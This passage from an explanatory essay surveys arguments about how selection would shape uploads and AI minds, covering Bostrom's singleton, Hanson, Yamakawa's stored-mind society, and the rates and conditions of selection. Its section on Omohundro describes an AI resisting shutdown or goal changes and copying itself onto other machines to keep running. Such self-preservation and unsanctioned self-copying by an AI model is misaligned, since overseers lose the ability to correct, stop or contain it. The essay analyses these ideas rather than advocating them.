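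Music and jokes might survive as signals. People may dance or tell jokes partly to impress, much as a peacock's large tail lets peahens judge his health because only a healthy male can grow one. Bostrom is sceptical, since uploads might not reproduce sexually and could have an auditor inspect their minds and certify their abilities, just as professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

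A group can lose to competitors without going extinct. If minds that keep their leisure increase by 1% a year and tireless workers by 2%, starting from equal numbers, then after 700 years the leisured minds will have multiplied about a thousandfold but will make up only about a thousandth of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the workers would have taken resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cared only about whether good lives continued would find it less alarming.

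### Copying as a means to other goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to protect that goal and to gather resources. A chess-playing robot whose only goal was to win would win fewer games if someone switched it off or changed its goal to painting, so it would have a reason to prevent both. More computers would help it play better, and copies on other machines would carry on if the first one stopped. If each machine has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five of a set of five will fail that year is 1 in 100,000. A system that could act in the wider world might therefore copy itself without any desire to reproduce.

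On this argument, the system would make copies only while they helped with its goal. It would want them to share that goal exactly, because a copy with a different goal, such as painting, would compete with it for the same computers.

Hanson makes a stronger prediction in *On Evolved Values*. People have a jumble of desires that once led to offspring, but he expects that after enough further evolution their descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply value having more descendants. He reasons that a general goal is a better guide than a jumble of desires when environments vary and change. For example, a direct desire for descendants would not mislead people the way a taste for sugar does once sweets are cheap.

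It is doubtful, however, that minds that spread must want descendants for their own sake. A mind that wanted to fill the galaxy with libraries a million years from now would have good reason to multiply as fast as it could first. Selection would favor it as much as a mind that wanted descendants for their own sake, and it would fall behind only when it stopped multiplying to build the libraries.

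### A society that starts minds on demand

In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo assume that all life shares one ultimate goal, the "survival of information". Living things last only by constantly repairing and copying their structure, which requires information to survive, and Yamakawa and Matsuo know of no other promising candidate for a universal goal. They concede that this doesn't prove their case. They are describing something that lasting systems do, and calling it a goal has the same problem as saying that evolution aims at reproduction. They also have a practical motive for their assumption, since the most powerful minds would have less to fight over if they all wanted the same thing.

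*Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) describes a society designed around this idea. Organisms preserve their information by keeping many similar bodies alive, each competing for itself, and Yamakawa blames this for waste and war. Digital minds could be stored as files and run only when the society had work for them. The society would share all its designs and could build a new mind for a task without making it resemble any parent.

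Storage can replace multiplication as a way to keep information. A file with a 1% chance of loss each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. But if the society keeps three copies on independent machines and replaces any lost ones every year, the chance of losing all three in the same year at some point in those 1,000 years is about 1 in 1,000. This still requires copying, though the number of copies never grows. It is less clear how such a society could compete with a neighbour that ran all its minds all the time and used every spare resource to make more.

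### Four conditions

Most of these predictions could come true under some conditions. Those conditions differ in how much minds vary, what copies value, whether there are competitors and how fast each process runs.

| Prediction | Variation | Values of copies | Competitors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković: the drive to expand fades | Few minds want to expand | Expansionists' copies often lose the wish | None that keep expanding | Minds lose the wish faster than expansionists multiply |
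| Hanson: selection continues | Minds differ in how they spread | Mostly the same as the original's | Many | Copying outpaces the growth of resources |
| Bostrom: valued traits may disappear | New variants keep arising | Similar enough for selection to act | Many, with no single power over them | Selection acts before anyone can coordinate |
| Omohundro: copying serves other goals | Little variation in goals | Exactly the same | Any number | Minds secure their goals before these drift |
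| Yamakawa: a shared goal replaces multiplication | Many designs, one ultimate goal | The shared goal stays fixed | None outside the society | The society checks new designs before they spread |

### How much variation would remain?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that many things that compete hardly evolve. Companies differ, and some fail, but a successful company does not produce many close copies of itself over many generations. Without such copying, selection can remove bad companies but can't build up improvements. Perfect copying can also stop improvement, as it did in Hintze's experiments.

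Hanson's few dozen founders illustrate the limit. Choosing the best of 32 people supplies 5 bits of functional information (log2 32), and choosing the best of a trillion adjustments supplies another 40. Those 45 bits are about enough to find nine or ten letters of Arthur's combination lock by blind search. Investors could gain many more bits by repeatedly adjusting the best version so far, so Hanson's prediction depends on many rounds of selection, not just many copies.

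Random copying errors are unlikely to supply the variation that selection needs. Bostrom notes that uploads could avoid them by checking each copy against the original several times before running it. If one check misses one error in a million, three independent checks miss one in 10^18. But checking would not remove the other sources of variation he lists, such as learning, upgrades and new combinations of modules. Some people alive today would also gladly make endless copies of themselves, so a ban on new variants would come too late.

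According to a more radical argument, no system can escape selection on its own code and hardware. Even a single AI that ruled the world would have many parts that wear out and need replacing. If some chips or pieces of code affected the world in ways that led to more parts like them, they would spread inside the system. Any controller meant to stop this would also have parts subject to the same selection.

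This argument is right that a large system is also a population, but a small advantage doesn't guarantee that a part will spread. If a faulty design gained 1% at each round of replacement, and inspectors removed 5% of the parts that had it, it would decline by about 4% a round. The worrying variants are those that inspectors can't recognise, like the evasive programs that survive a clean-up. Even these need not change the whole system's goals, since a chip can spread simply because it lasts longer.

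### Would copies keep their values?

Selection can act on goals only if copies tend to inherit them. Suppose the expansionists double in each period, and then 10% of them lose interest in expanding. Their numbers grow 1.8-fold per period, and the remaining 1% need 7.8 periods instead of 6.64 to match the original population. If 60% lose interest, the expansionists decline by a fifth each period. Ćirković could therefore be right even if some expansionists remain, provided that more than half of them lose interest with every doubling. He gives no reason to expect such a high rate, and expansionists who anticipated it could fix their copies' goals in advance.

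Digital minds would have several ways to preserve their goals. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers AI systems that can do nearly all human work. These systems need not age or die, error correction could preserve a detailed record of their values, and it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. This supports Omohundro's expectation that goals can last. But fixed goals do not end selection. They stop change within a lineage and make competition between lineages more effective, because each lineage keeps whatever made it spread.

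Exact copying does not guarantee cooperation either. A mind that wants libraries built will welcome a copy that wants the same, but copies that each want to keep themselves running may compete for one computer. Yamakawa's society needs goals that copies can pursue together.

### Would there be competitors?

Bostrom suggests changing which traits succeed, for example by taxing minds that outsource everything and subsidising those that keep the qualities people value. In a region where the two kinds start with equal resources, the outsourcers' resources might grow by 10% a year while the others' stayed level. An annual tax of about 4.5% on the outsourcers' resources, given to the others, would make both grow by 5% and keep their shares equal. But a neighbouring region that contained only outsourcers would still grow by 10%. If the regions started out the same size, the neighbour would be about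 ten times as large after 50 years, so selection would again favour outsourcers, this time through competition between regions.

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top and therefore no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. It would not have to run everything, and it could allow experiments as long as it could step in when one threatened its rules.

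The word "only" seems too strong, because Assadi lists two alternatives to a world government. Independent powers might make agreements that hold, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did when they rotated fishing spots and policed the system themselves. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a region could ignore a larger neighbour. In the tax example, the slower region would still make up a shrinking share of the world, but it could live as it liked. Stone Age foragers had none of these protections. Farmers could feed more people on the same land and tended to win fights over it, so farming spread, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. If each of the three safeguards had an even chance of arising when the others failed, the chance of having none would be one in eight.

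A singleton would not necessarily end selection either. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour minds that were good at influencing that government. A government strong enough to stop evolution altogether might slowly decay, and would be safe only until it met a civilisation from elsewhere. Ćirković fears that an empire's armies would tempt it into tyranny, but Hanson thinks tyranny is a risk of preventing expansion, since that might require a government to keep every colonist's personality nearly the same for a million years. Yamakawa's thrifty society would likewise have to include every serious competitor or be able to defend itself against those it leaves out.

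### How fast would each process run?

Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days, far faster than an economy normally grows. Even if the economy doubled every four weeks and the population every week, an average income of 100 times the cost of running a mind would fall to that cost in about nine weeks. A government that took a year to agree on limits would be too late to prevent this.

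Selection on small differences is slower. A variant that leaves 1% more copies than its rivals takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%. If each generation lasts 20 years, as with humans, that is more than 18,000 years. If each lasts a day, it is two and a half years, so Yudkowsky's requirement of many generations would be easy to meet. A society that redesigned all its minds every year could still interrupt the process, because the variant would reach only about 28% of the population in a year. Assadi argues that rapid technological change already protects people in a similar way, because the advantageous traits keep changing before selection can spread them through the population. If technology stopped advancing, selection might have time to do so.

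Expansion through space has a speed limit, so expansionists could not keep doubling at a steady rate, as *Transcend Or Die* assumes they would. If their frontier advances at a constant speed, the volume inside it grows with the cube of time. They would still overtake minds that stayed at home, but it would take longer.

Distance also limits how long anyone has to coordinate. In *Biting Evolution Bullets*, Hanson places the crucial period just after interstellar colonisation becomes possible. While the region around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows and enough different kinds of colonists are moving away fast enough, no threat or reward from that region can control what they do.
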